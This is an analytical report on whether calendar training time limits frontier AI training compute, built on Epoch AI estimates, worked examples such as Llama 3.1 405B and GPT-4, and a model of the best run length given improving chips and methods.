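# Is training time a binding constraint on frontier AI compute?

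## How training time enters a model's compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, through a long series of small corrections. The model's training compute is the total arithmetic these corrections require, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest models, use many thousands of specialised chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. A training run is the continuous process that produces one model's weights, and its duration is the calendar time from start to end.

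Arguments about training compute usually focus on chips, money and electricity. In *The longest training run*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) called training duration an often overlooked factor and argued that it has a ceiling, which they put at 14 to 15 months. Runs of several years may not be worthwhile, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first or achieve more. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of the ceiling to about nine months. A commenter from Epoch AI, replying to the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, put recent large runs at up to 90 days. If both estimates are right, developers can increase compute by a factor of only roughly three by running training for longer.

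Forecasts of compute growth have to assume how long training runs will last. Epoch AI's study of how far training can scale by 2030 assumes runs of two to nine months, and the same chips can do 4.5 times as much computation in nine months as in two.

### Compute as a product

Four quantities fix the compute of a run:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds*

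Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute infers compute from published details, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling training infrastructure, lists other losses included in the utilisation figure, such as slow chips that hold up the rest, pauses to save progress, and chips that slow down when they overheat.

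"Useful" in that definition means arithmetic that the model requires. When Google trained its PaLM model on 6,144 chips, the hardware ran at 57.8 per cent of peak counting all the arithmetic it did, but at only 46.2 per cent counting just the useful part. *MLSYSIM* attributes the gap partly to recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results and then calculate them again. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year among the 22 models for which it had figures. Most of the growth in training compute has come from faster chips, more chips and longer runs.

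Epoch AI's guide estimates the training compute of one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training it took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The calculation uses only the product of chips and days, so 25 chips for 100 days would give the same answer as 250 chips for 10 days.

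For a modern example the best documented run is probably that of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024. It is well behind the frontier by now; Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a later model from the company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some thirteen times as much. But the inputs are public. Epoch AI gives 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 72 days. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports utilisation between 38 and 43 per cent. Taking 40 per cent:

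*16,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (72 × 86,400) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. As a rule of thumb, a model of this type needs about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives the same figure without any hardware details.

The 72 days are calendar days, so they include time lost to interruptions. Meta counted 466 interruptions over one 54-day stretch, most of them unplanned and most of those due to hardware, but kept effective training time above 90 per cent. At 41 per cent utilisation, 16,384 chips would take about 66 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without interruption, or 74 days if a tenth of the time were lost, so the reported 72 days is about what one would expect.

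In the formula, chips and days are perfect substitutes, so doubling the chips halves the time needed for the same compute. A run of 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 36 days on 32,000 chips, 144 days on 8,000, and 288 days on 4,000. The 288-day run would exceed Epoch AI's nine months.

In practice, doubling the chips doesn't quite halve the training time. Meta reached 43 per cent utilisation on 8,192 chips and 41 per cent on 16,384, so doubling the chips cut the time by a factor of about 1.9 and used about 5 per cent more chip-hours. This loss is small but should grow at larger scales. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, expect it to become serious for three-month runs beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, a few hundred times the compute of Meta's run.

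### Which training, and until when

All the Llama figures so far are for pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining is one long job in which every update to the weights builds on the one before. Meta's job used up to 16,000 chips working in lockstep, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart.

Post-training is the training done after pre-training to turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and does particular tasks well. Meta did this in six rounds. In each round, people compared the model's answers and marked which they preferred. Meta then trained the model on good examples, many of them produced by the model itself, and after that on the recorded preferences. Each round needed new judgements of the latest models, so part of the time went to human work that a larger cluster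 would not have shortened.

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and a scoring procedure grades the attempts. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, takes time to finish. In 2024 Meta avoided the more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because it found them less stable and harder to scale. The field has changed since then, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting large amounts of compute into models that have already been through pretraining. The pretraining duration of such a model leaves out a part of the run that may be long, so two published durations are comparable only if they cover the same stages.

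A training run can also end months before the model's release, while the company tests the model, adds safeguards, or decides whether to publish it at all. Meta's July 2024 paper includes test results for versions of its text model that handle images, video and speech, but the company held those versions back because they were still under development. Using their release date as the end of training would overstate how long they were trained.

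### Calendar, budget and installed chips

Training time is a *binding* constraint if loosening it, with everything else held fixed, would lead the developer to use more compute in the run. Long runs alone don't show that time is binding. Suppose a company limits every run to nine months, but the budget for this run is spent after three. Extending the limit to twelve months would not change the run, so the limit is not binding.

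Time, money or chips could limit a training run's compute, and discussions of long training runs often fail to distinguish these limits. A developer is *time-constrained* if its schedule keeps it from training for longer and so using more compute. It is *cost-constrained* if it lacks money for the run, and *capacity-constrained* if it lacks chips that are installed and free to use.

A tight budget does not by itself call for a long training run, because chips rent by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a price of about $3.50 per chip-hour for an H100 in September 2024. At that price, a developer with $8.4 million can buy 2.4 million chip-hours and use them as 1,000 chips for 100 days or 10,000 chips for ten days. Both runs cost the same and provide the same compute if utilisation holds up, but the second produces the model three months sooner. Meta's run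 would have cost about $97 million at the same price, whether it took 72 days or 36 days with twice as many chips.

Sevilla and colleagues point out that the price of computing falls over time, so a developer who rents chips has good reason to wait and then train briefly on a great many of them just before its deadline. They add that this holds only if the run needs a small fraction of the capacity on the market. A developer that wants 100,000 chips for ten days may be unable to rent them.

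A developer with a fixed stock of chips, by contrast, can only get more chip-hours by training for longer. If it owns 1,000 chips and can't get more this year, 100 days of training gives it 2.4 million chip-hours, and it has to train for 200 days to reach 4.8 million. A long run is the natural response to this shortage of chips.

Frontier developers are often in roughly this position, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large cluster usually takes one to two years to build. xAI built its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but that was exceptional. A company that decides today to train a bigger model has to work mostly with chips it ordered some time ago, and some of those may be busy serving customers or running experiments. Meta's cluster held 24,000 GPUs, and the Llama run used at most 16,000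 of them. Transformer lists the prospect of tying up chips for months as one reason companies have held back from very large runs.

The budget for a training run is also much smaller than the firm's budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Cost can therefore limit a run even at a very rich company, if the company thinks the next dollar is better spent elsewhere.

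A simple model shows how the three limits interact. Let *N* be the number of chips free for the run, *T* the longest duration the developer will accept, *B* the budget and *p* the price of a chip-hour. (For chips the developer owns, *p* is whatever the hour would have been worth in some other use.) The developer can use *N* × *T* chip-hours before it runs out of chips and time, and *B*/*p* before it runs out of money. The run gets the smaller of the two:

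*chip-hours used = min(N × T, B/p)*

With 16,000 chips, a maximum of 90 days and a price of $3.50 per chip-hour, *N* × *T* is about 34.6 million chip-hours and costs about $121 million. If the budget is below that, the developer is cost-constrained, and neither another month nor another thousand chips would add any compute. If the budget is above it, the budget no longer limits compute, but training time and the number of chips both do. Ten per cent more of either then gives ten per cent more compute.

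The same run can be both time-constrained and capacity-constrained, so evidence for one constraint is not evidence against the other. The two limits differ in how they arise and how easily a developer can change them. The developer partly chooses the training time, *T*, and that choice depends on how fast chips and methods improve and how harmful a delay would be. The number of chips, *N*, depends on orders placed a year or two before the run. A developer can get more chips installed by spending money early enough, so one that is short of chips during a run may have been short of money, or of confidence, when it placed the orders.

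## How long frontier training runs last

No developer publishes the longest run it would accept, so the closest evidence is how long past runs took. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training duration of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that now trains for three months would reach Epoch AI's nine-month ceiling in a little over three years. But the growth may already have stopped. Since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, the largest runs of known length have all taken about three months, and there is little reliable public information about the runs of 2026.

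### The 1.4x trend

Epoch AI's database of notable AI models had 38 language models that were released after 2020, were among the five largest by training compute when they came out, and had an estimated training duration. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of duration against publication date, which assumes that durations grow by the same factor every year.

The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI calculated it with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing models at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and refitting the line to each draw to see how much the slope varied. The interval is fairly narrow, but it reflects only the scatter between models, so it doesn't show whether many of the duration estimates are wrong in the same direction.

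Training time has grown more slowly in wider samples of models. *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) found that it has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010 across all notable models except those fine-tuned from an existing one. The Epoch AI commenter on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* put the growth at about 30 per cent a year over the last decade. The post itself, which tested Epoch AI's theory in 2023 on 95 training runs, found no relationship on average between the year of a run and its length.

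These samples differ mainly in how many small models they contain. Notable models can be small. For 2023, Epoch AI lists both GPT-4, which trained for 95 days, and Swift, a drone-racing system that trained in under an hour. Developers have no particular reason to train small models longer each year, so including them lowers the measured growth in average training time. Starting the sample in 2010 lowers it further, because some early runs were already long for their size. A small language model from Johns Hopkins University took 21 days to train in 2010.

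The 2023 test did find that the longest run of each year was getting longer, with the caveat that this might be an artefact. The data included many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years, and the longest of many runs will usually exceed the longest of a few. The 1.4 figure is the most relevant of these estimates to what limits frontier developers because it covers only them, but it also rests on the fewest models.

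### How much longer runs added to compute

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, their speed and the length of runs, using frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

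The factors multiply, so Epoch AI compares their logarithms to work out the shares. The natural logarithm of 1.53 is 0.43, which is a third of the three logarithms' total of 1.29.

Epoch AI has applied the same third to a later period, and there it looks too high. A preview version of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives growth in frontier training compute of 4.8x a year since 2020 and credits longer runs with about one-third of it. But if durations grew by 1.4x a year, their share is

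*ln 1.4 / ln 4.8 = 0.34 / 1.57 ≈ 21 per cent*

Slower growth in duration explains more than half of the difference. Dividing the logarithm of 1.4, instead of 1.53, by the original total of 1.29 lowers the share from 33 to 26 per cent. The other five points come from using a higher estimate of total compute growth. The three factors in the table multiply to about 3.6x a year, while Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same period is 4.2x. Epoch AI attributes this gap to missing data. It knows the chips used for some models and the training duration for others, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. For the largest language models since 2020, the direct estimate is higher still, at 4.8x a year.

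It is harder to say why durations grew by 1.53x in one analysis and 1.4x in the other, because Epoch AI changed both the period and the sample. The period probably matters more. In Epoch AI's list of run lengths, the five largest models of 2018 trained for a median of four days, and the five largest of 2020 for a median of 30. Starting the trend after 2020 instead of in 2018 leaves out this increase.

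The choice of sample may also matter. When Epoch AI narrowed its decomposition from the ten largest models to the five largest, the share due to more chips rose from 40 to 48 per cent, leaving less for duration and chip speed. But the difference between the samples was not statistically significant, and the ranges around 1.53 and 1.4 overlap, so part of the gap could be noise.

In the preview analysis, Epoch AI also calculated how much compute each frontier model would have used if its chips had run for exactly one year. This hypothetical compute grew 3.2x a year, while actual compute grew 4.8x, which implies that training durations grew 1.5x a year and supplied about 26 per cent of the growth in compute. Only 19 models had the figures needed. A fifth to a quarter therefore seems a better estimate of the share than a third for the years since 2020.

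### Durations of named models

The usual figure for GPT-4's training time comes from leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited by Transformer, which indicates that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 95 days, that would mean the chips averaged 33 per cent of their peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second each, which is within the normal range. This is a weak check on the leak if Epoch AI's estimate relies on the same data, as it may well do. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that GPT-4 had finished training "in August or so" of 2022. If he and the leak are both right, the run began around May.

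Epoch AI has published two durations for Llama 3.1 405B, 72 days in one place and 89 in its list of run lengths, even though many of the model's details are public. The shorter figure fits Meta's reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent better, because 89 days on 16,000 chips would mean an average of only about 31 per cent. The longer figure may include periods when Meta used fewer chips, or some work after the main pretraining. It is nearly a quarter longer than the other, a difference equal to more than seven months of growth in run length at 1.4x a year.

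OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the largest recent run for which anyone has given a duration, and that duration is probably an assumption. Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but not how long it took. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave about the same number of chips in a post that Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces, also without a duration. The news site Infobae reports that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. It names no source for the days. Multiplying its own inputs gives almost exactly its cost range:

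*100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $2.50 = $540 million*

*100,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $3.50 = $1,008 million*

So the figure of 90 to 120 days looks like an input to someone's cost calculation, perhaps chosen because earlier large runs took about that long. It is poor evidence that Astra's run was a normal length.

The two-month figure for a planned xAI model with 10 trillion parameters (weights) has a similar weakness. It comes second-hand from the blog of MindStudio, a software company, which attributes it to Elon Musk, who runs xAI. It is also a forecast and covers only pretraining.

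Musk gave only the end of training for two smaller xAI models. On 25 May 2026 he announced that V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished training, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. On 18 July he said that a model with 2 trillion parameters, the basis for Grok 4.6, would finish its initial training the following week, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reported. The second model's initial training took at most about nine weeks if xAI trained the two one after the other, but it could have taken much longer if the runs overlapped.

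The table below shows these figures alongside others from Epoch AI's list. "Listed" marks durations from that list, which does not distinguish durations disclosed by developers from estimates.

| Model | Released | Training duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | Listed |
| PaLM 540B | April 2022 | 64 days | Listed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 90–100 days | Leaked |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 days | Listed |
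| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | Listed |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 days | Listed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 72 or 89 days | Epoch AI's figures; Meta disclosed chips and utilisation |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | Listed |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 133 days | Listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 90–120 days | Press figure without a source, probably assumed |
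| xAI's 10-trillion-parameter model | Planned | About two months, pretraining only | Forecast attributed to Musk |

Among the largest models, most of the increase in training time seems to have happened by 2023. The median duration for each year's five largest models in Epoch AI's list rose from 32 days in 2021 to 60 in 2022 and 95 in 2023, then fell to 89 in 2024. A trend line with a single slope cannot show this levelling off. Epoch AI calculates that durations will reach 8.6 months in May 2027. Working backwards from there at 1.4x a year gives about two months at the time of GPT-4's release and four months at the time of Grok 3's, but GPT-4 took longer to train than this estimate and Grok 3 took less time.

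Compute kept growing even though runs did not get longer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times as much as GPT-4, in a run of roughly the same length. The two models were released 23 months apart, so compute grew about 4.3x a year, close to the long-term rate. That growth must have come from the number of chips, their speed and how well xAI used them. Two models are a small sample, but developers evidently could keep scaling for two years without training for longer. They may have stopped at about three months because they were unwilling to wait, in which case time was binding well below nine months, or because they had spent what they meant to spend on the run.

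Epoch AI's data don't show whether runs have lengthened since then. Its *AI scaling* page lists 24 November 2026 as the latest update to a database of more than 3,700 models, but none of the recent analyses on that page covers run length. The newest entry in Epoch AI's list of durations is EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025. LG AI Research trained it with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, so the most recent frontier model in the list is Grok 3.

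### What the durations leave out

Secrecy is the largest problem. Epoch AI's list omits all of Anthropic's Claude models, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, every OpenAI language model after GPT-4 and every version of Gemini after 1.0. In the preview analysis, Epoch AI had estimates of both compute and duration for only 19 of 42 frontier models. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* began its 2023 test with 746 training runs and ended with 95, mostly because the length of the others was missing. Many of the AI researchers contacted by email for the paper did not reply, and many who did said they could not reveal the information.

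Developers that disclose training times may also differ from those that don't. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days to train, twice as long as Grok 3, but used about one per cent of the compute, or roughly 180 times less per day. A sample with many developers that are short of chips will make frontier runs look longer than they are.

Some of the estimates could err in the opposite direction. The 100 days for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the 90 days for Grok 3 are suspiciously round. If analysts fill gaps by assuming that a large run takes about as long as GPT-4's did, their estimates will cluster around three months however long the runs actually took. This could explain some of the apparent levelling off since 2023.

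Restarts and changes of plan make it unclear what to count as training time. According to the 2023 test, members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that OpenAI had changed the hardware partway through training GPT-4 and that this had lengthened the run. Calendar time includes such a delay, but an estimate that divides total compute by the speed of the chips leaves it out.

The longest run in the 2023 test lasted 180 days and dated from 2019. Epoch AI's list now has only one 2019 run longer than three months, a 296-day run for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. If these are the same run, the two figures differ by almost four months. At 296 days, it would also have exceeded the nine-month ceiling, though with only about a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

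The end of a run can be just as hard to pin down. Musk announced in May that V9-Medium had completed its training, but Basenor reported that supervised fine-tuning was already under way then and reinforcement learning was still to come. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after the August date Brockman gave for the end of its training, so counting to the release would make the run ten months long instead of three.

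The gap between training and release also affects the 1.4x trend, because Epoch AI dates each model by its publication. If companies now release models sooner after training than OpenAI did with GPT-4, publication dates are closer together than the training runs were, and the trend overstates growth. The error is probably small, since a gap that shrank by six months over four years of releases would make true growth of 1.35x a year appear as 1.4x.

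Long post-training could matter much more. The list of run lengths excludes models fine-tuned from an existing base model, so it may omit months of reinforcement learning on a model that a company pretrained earlier. For the models it includes, the list does not show which training stages the days cover, so months of reinforcement learning might be missing there too.

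## Why starting later can beat training longer

Epoch AI calculated its nine-month ceiling from how fast chips and training methods improve, without using data on how long developers train. A developer that has to finish a model by a certain date could train the whole time, or it could wait, buy better chips and train for the time left. If chips and methods improve fast enough, the shorter run achieves more for the same money. The calculation gives good reason to avoid runs of two years or more, but it shows little difference between six months and twelve.

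### A deadline and improving chips

Sevilla and colleagues assume that the developer has a fixed budget, buys all its chips when it starts training at time *S*, and trains until the deadline, *T*. It wants as much training compute per dollar as it can get.

Let *H* be the price-performance of chips, meaning the FLOP per second that a dollar's worth of them provides, and suppose that it grows exponentially:

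*H(S) = H₀ × e^(g × S)*

Here *H₀* is today's price-performance and *g* is the growth rate, equal to the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Chips that get 1.35 times better each year have *g* = ln 1.35 = 0.30. The run lasts *L* = *T* − *S*, so the compute from each dollar is

*F = H(S) × L = H₀ × e^(g × (T − L)) × L*

A delay improves the chips and shortens the run. With *g* at 0.30, waiting a month makes the chips about 2.5 per cent better. In a planned run of four years, that month is 2.1 per cent of the training time, so waiting is worthwhile. In a run of one year it is 8.3 per cent, and waiting is a mistake. In general, a short delay of *d* years improves the chips by a fraction *g* × *d* and removes a fraction *d*/*L* of the training time. These are equal when

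*L = 1/g*

Setting the derivative of *F* to zero gives the same answer. The best duration depends only on the rate of improvement, not on the budget, the deadline or the quality of today's chips. Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g* 0.281 and the best duration 3.6 years.

The same duration follows without a fixed deadline, which matters because companies are often willing to wait for a better result. In a half-joking 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when a researcher with a big calculation should wait and buy a faster computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machines then finishes earliest if it starts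 today. For a longer one, the researcher should wait until new machines can do it in 26 months. For example, a calculation that would now take 41.2 months finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year before starting.

Those 26 months are 18/ln 2, which is 1/*g* again. So a developer that wants a particular model as early as possible should train for the same length of time as one that wants the largest model by a particular date, provided the job is big enough to make waiting worthwhile.

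Sevilla and colleagues give a different argument for the deadline, based on competition. Many companies start training runs at different times, so the model trained with the most compute in a given quarter's releases will come from the company whose run was closest to the optimal length. This argument holds only if the companies have similar budgets. A company with three times its rivals' money can train for an inefficient length of time and still release the model trained with the most compute.

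### Better methods and bigger budgets

Algorithmic progress has the same effect as faster chips if the developer fixes its methods at the start of the run. A developer that waits a year starts with better methods, which make every chip-hour more productive. The developer is then maximising effective compute, so the rate of algorithmic progress adds to the rate of hardware improvement.

For improvements in methods, Sevilla and colleagues used a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Including this rate makes the best duration 1/(0.281 + 0.541) = 1.2 years, which is the source of the original ceiling of 14 to 15 months.

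Sevilla and colleagues estimated that spending on large runs was growing faster than either, at a rate of 1.03, or a factor of 2.8 a year. If a developer that waits can also spend more, the best duration falls to 1/(0.281 + 0.541 + 1.03), about 6.5 months. They first published this figure as 2.5 months because the calculation used 3.84 instead of 1.03. They corrected the error in 2023, but parts of their text still give the old figure.

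Waiting for a bigger budget gives a company more dollars to spend but, unlike waiting for better chips, doesn't get more out of each dollar. The company could instead start now and buy more chips during the run as new money comes in, so starting early would no longer mean giving up the later money. Leaving aside improvements in training methods, the best duration then goes back to 3.6 years, the same as if budgets were not growing.

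In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added the case in which the developer buys chips throughout the run but keeps the methods it started with. Write *g_H*, *g_S* and *g_I* for the growth rates of hardware, software and investment. The best duration is then the *L* that solves

*(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/(g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1*

There is no algebraic solution, but solving numerically at the rates above gives 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. Rising budgets matter here too, because they put much of the run's compute near its end, when its methods are most outdated. The developer therefore gains more by starting later with better methods.

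| What grows while the developer waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Best duration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | No | 3.6 years |
| Price-performance and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Price-performance and methods | No | 1.2 years |
| Price-performance, methods and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Price-performance and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Price-performance, methods and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

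Training methods have clearly been improving, so the 3.6-year cases mainly show how the model works. The realistic cases range from about six to fifteen months, and all use growth rates that were already old when the report came out.

### The 2025 estimate

Epoch AI updated the case with better chips and methods in 2025. It estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year and that price-performance grows by 1.35x a year. The best duration is then

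*1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months*

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline two years away. At these rates, improvements in chips and methods together make each dollar 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive per year of delay. The last column of the table shows the length of the run multiplied by its productivity, measured in months of training with today's chips and methods.

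| Start | Length of run | Productivity at the start | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 1.0 | 24 |
| After 12 months | 12 months | 4.1 | 49 |
| After 15.4 months | 8.6 months | 6.0 | 52 |
| After 18 months | 6 months | 8.2 | 49 |
| After 21 months | 3 months | 11.6 | 35 |

The developer that starts now gets less than half of what it could have had by starting later, even though its chips run the whole time. Most of the gain from waiting comes from better methods. If only price-performance improved, the run that starts now would do the most computation of the five.

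Epoch AI's confidence interval for the best duration is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of this uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress, which it puts at 2x to 6x a year. If chips improve by 35 per cent a year, the best duration is 12.1 months with algorithmic progress of 2x and 5.7 months with 6x. The rate for chips matters much less. Raising it to 49 per cent, Epoch AI's newer estimate of annual growth in performance per dollar, shortens the best duration only from 8.6 to 8.0 months.

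The update leaves out rising budgets because developers can probably add newly bought chips during a run, with some engineering effort. This omission would be justified if methods could also change during the run, but the case added in May 2026 shows that rising budgets still shorten the best run when methods are frozen. With the 2025 rates and the 2022 figure for budget growth, the equation for that case gives a best run of about 6.6 months. The nine-month ceiling is therefore probably somewhat too high, if the rest of the model is right.

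### Which rate of algorithmic progress?

Other estimates of algorithmic progress span a wider range than Epoch AI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates roughly 2x to 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a common scale of capability, gives a central estimate of about 6x. When only models with the best methods of their time are counted, its estimate rises to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

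At the slow end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of 0.92, or 2.5x a year, with a range from 0.42 to 2.02 (1.5x to 7.5x). It relies most on an estimate of how fast the compute needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance has fallen. A developer deciding when to start training cares more about the compute needed to train the model, which may fall at a different speed.

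Some of the measured progress also gives no reason to delay pretraining. A company that finds a better post-training method can apply it to a model it began pretraining a year earlier. The rate in the formula should therefore include only progress in methods a developer has to choose at the start, such as the design of the network. Estimates that compare finished models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, are likely to include both kinds of progress. The 9x figure is therefore a doubtful guide to when to start a run, although it may be a fair estimate of how fast models improve overall.

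### What a developer loses by training too long

One can work out from the model how much a run of any length loses. Dividing the effective compute of a run of length *L* by that of the best run gives

*relative efficiency = g × L × e^(1 − g × L)*

With *g* at 1.4, close to the rate in the 2025 update, a one-year run yields about 6 per cent less effective compute than the same money could have bought by the same deadline. The loss is about 54 per cent for a two-year run and 83 per cent for a three-year run. These figures are calculated from the model, and nobody has measured such losses in real runs.

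The curve is flat around its peak, so any run of about 5 to 13 months comes within 10 per cent of the best result, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about *g*. A developer with another reason to train for a year, such as a shortage of chips, would lose very little. But a developer who trained for two years would need about 2.2 times the money to match the best result.

Runs can also be too short, and at the same rate a three-month run loses 33 per cent. How much developers could gain by training for longer than they do now depends on whether the start or the finish date is fixed. Going from three months to nine gives a developer three times the compute from the same chips if the start date stays the same. But if the finish date stays the same, the run has to start six months earlier, with worse chips and older methods, and in the model its effective compute rises by a factor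 of only about 1.5.

The next table repeats the calculation for different rates of algorithmic progress, with price-performance growing at 1.35x a year throughout.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best duration | Efficiency of a 3-month run | Efficiency of a 12-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 17.0 months | 40% | 95% |
| 2x | 12.1 months | 53% | 100% |
| 3x | 8.6 months | 67% | 94% |
| 6x | 5.7 months | 84% | 70% |
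| 9x | 4.8 months | 91% | 56% |
| 40x | 3.0 months | 100% | 20% |

If methods improve by 9x a year, the three-month runs that have been usual since GPT-4 are close to the best length, and developers have little to gain from longer ones. If methods improve by 3x a year, developers are leaving a third of their potential effective compute unused, so something other than the benefit of starting later must be keeping their runs short. The 3x rate seems more likely, because the higher estimates probably include progress that doesn't depend on the start date. But the evidence on algorithmic progress is too weak to rule out 9x.

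### Chips and methods that improve in jumps

The model treats progress as smooth, but new chips arrive in generations, every year or two. Suppose a new generation comes out every two years and is 1.35² = 1.82 times better than the last, and a developer has nine months until its deadline. If the new chips are three months away, the developer should wait, because the remaining six months of training would be equivalent to 6 × 1.82 = 10.9 months on the old chips. If the new chips are five months away, the remaining four months would be equivalent to only 7.3 months on the old chips, so the developer should start now. Just after a release, the developer has no reason to wait for hardware.

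One of the main objections in the 2023 study of 95 training runs is that most runs are too short to overlap with the release of a new chip, so starting slightly later would usually have brought no better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues expect that jumps in hardware performance would only occasionally change the best duration by a few months. That is plausible as an average over many runs, but for a developer deciding about one run, the release date of the next chip matters more than the average rate of hardware improvement.

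Methods may improve even less smoothly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of past efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, and transformers are the design that most language models now use. Most of the remaining gains came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

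A developer that began a two-year run just before a change like these would have wasted most of its money. Between such changes, waiting would have gained a developer much less than the average rate suggests. Nobody knows when the next one will come, so a developer can't plan a start date around it. The risk still favours shorter runs, because a company that finishes a run every few months can adopt a new design soon after it appears. Sevilla and colleagues make a similar point about uncertainty in general, borrowing from portfolio theory the idea that one shouldn't commit capital to long projects when the future is unclear. They offer this as an intuition and don't calculate its effect.

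*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds that the gains from better methods depend on scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods might have improved by only 20x in ten years, or 1.35x a year. At that rate, the best run would last about 20 months. Frontier runs are many orders of magnitude larger, and the measured gains at that scale are also larger, so this doesn't justify training frontier models longer. But a rate measured at one scale may be wrong at another.

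### Chips that outlast the run

In the model, a developer pays the full price of its chips for a single run and gets nothing from them afterwards. In reality, it can use them for another run or to serve customers, or rent them out. The dataset behind the 2023 study originally accounted for this by spreading the price of the chips over two years and counting only the run's share of that time as its cost. On that basis, a three-month run on $800 million of chips costs $100 million, and so does a six-month run on $400 million of the same chips.

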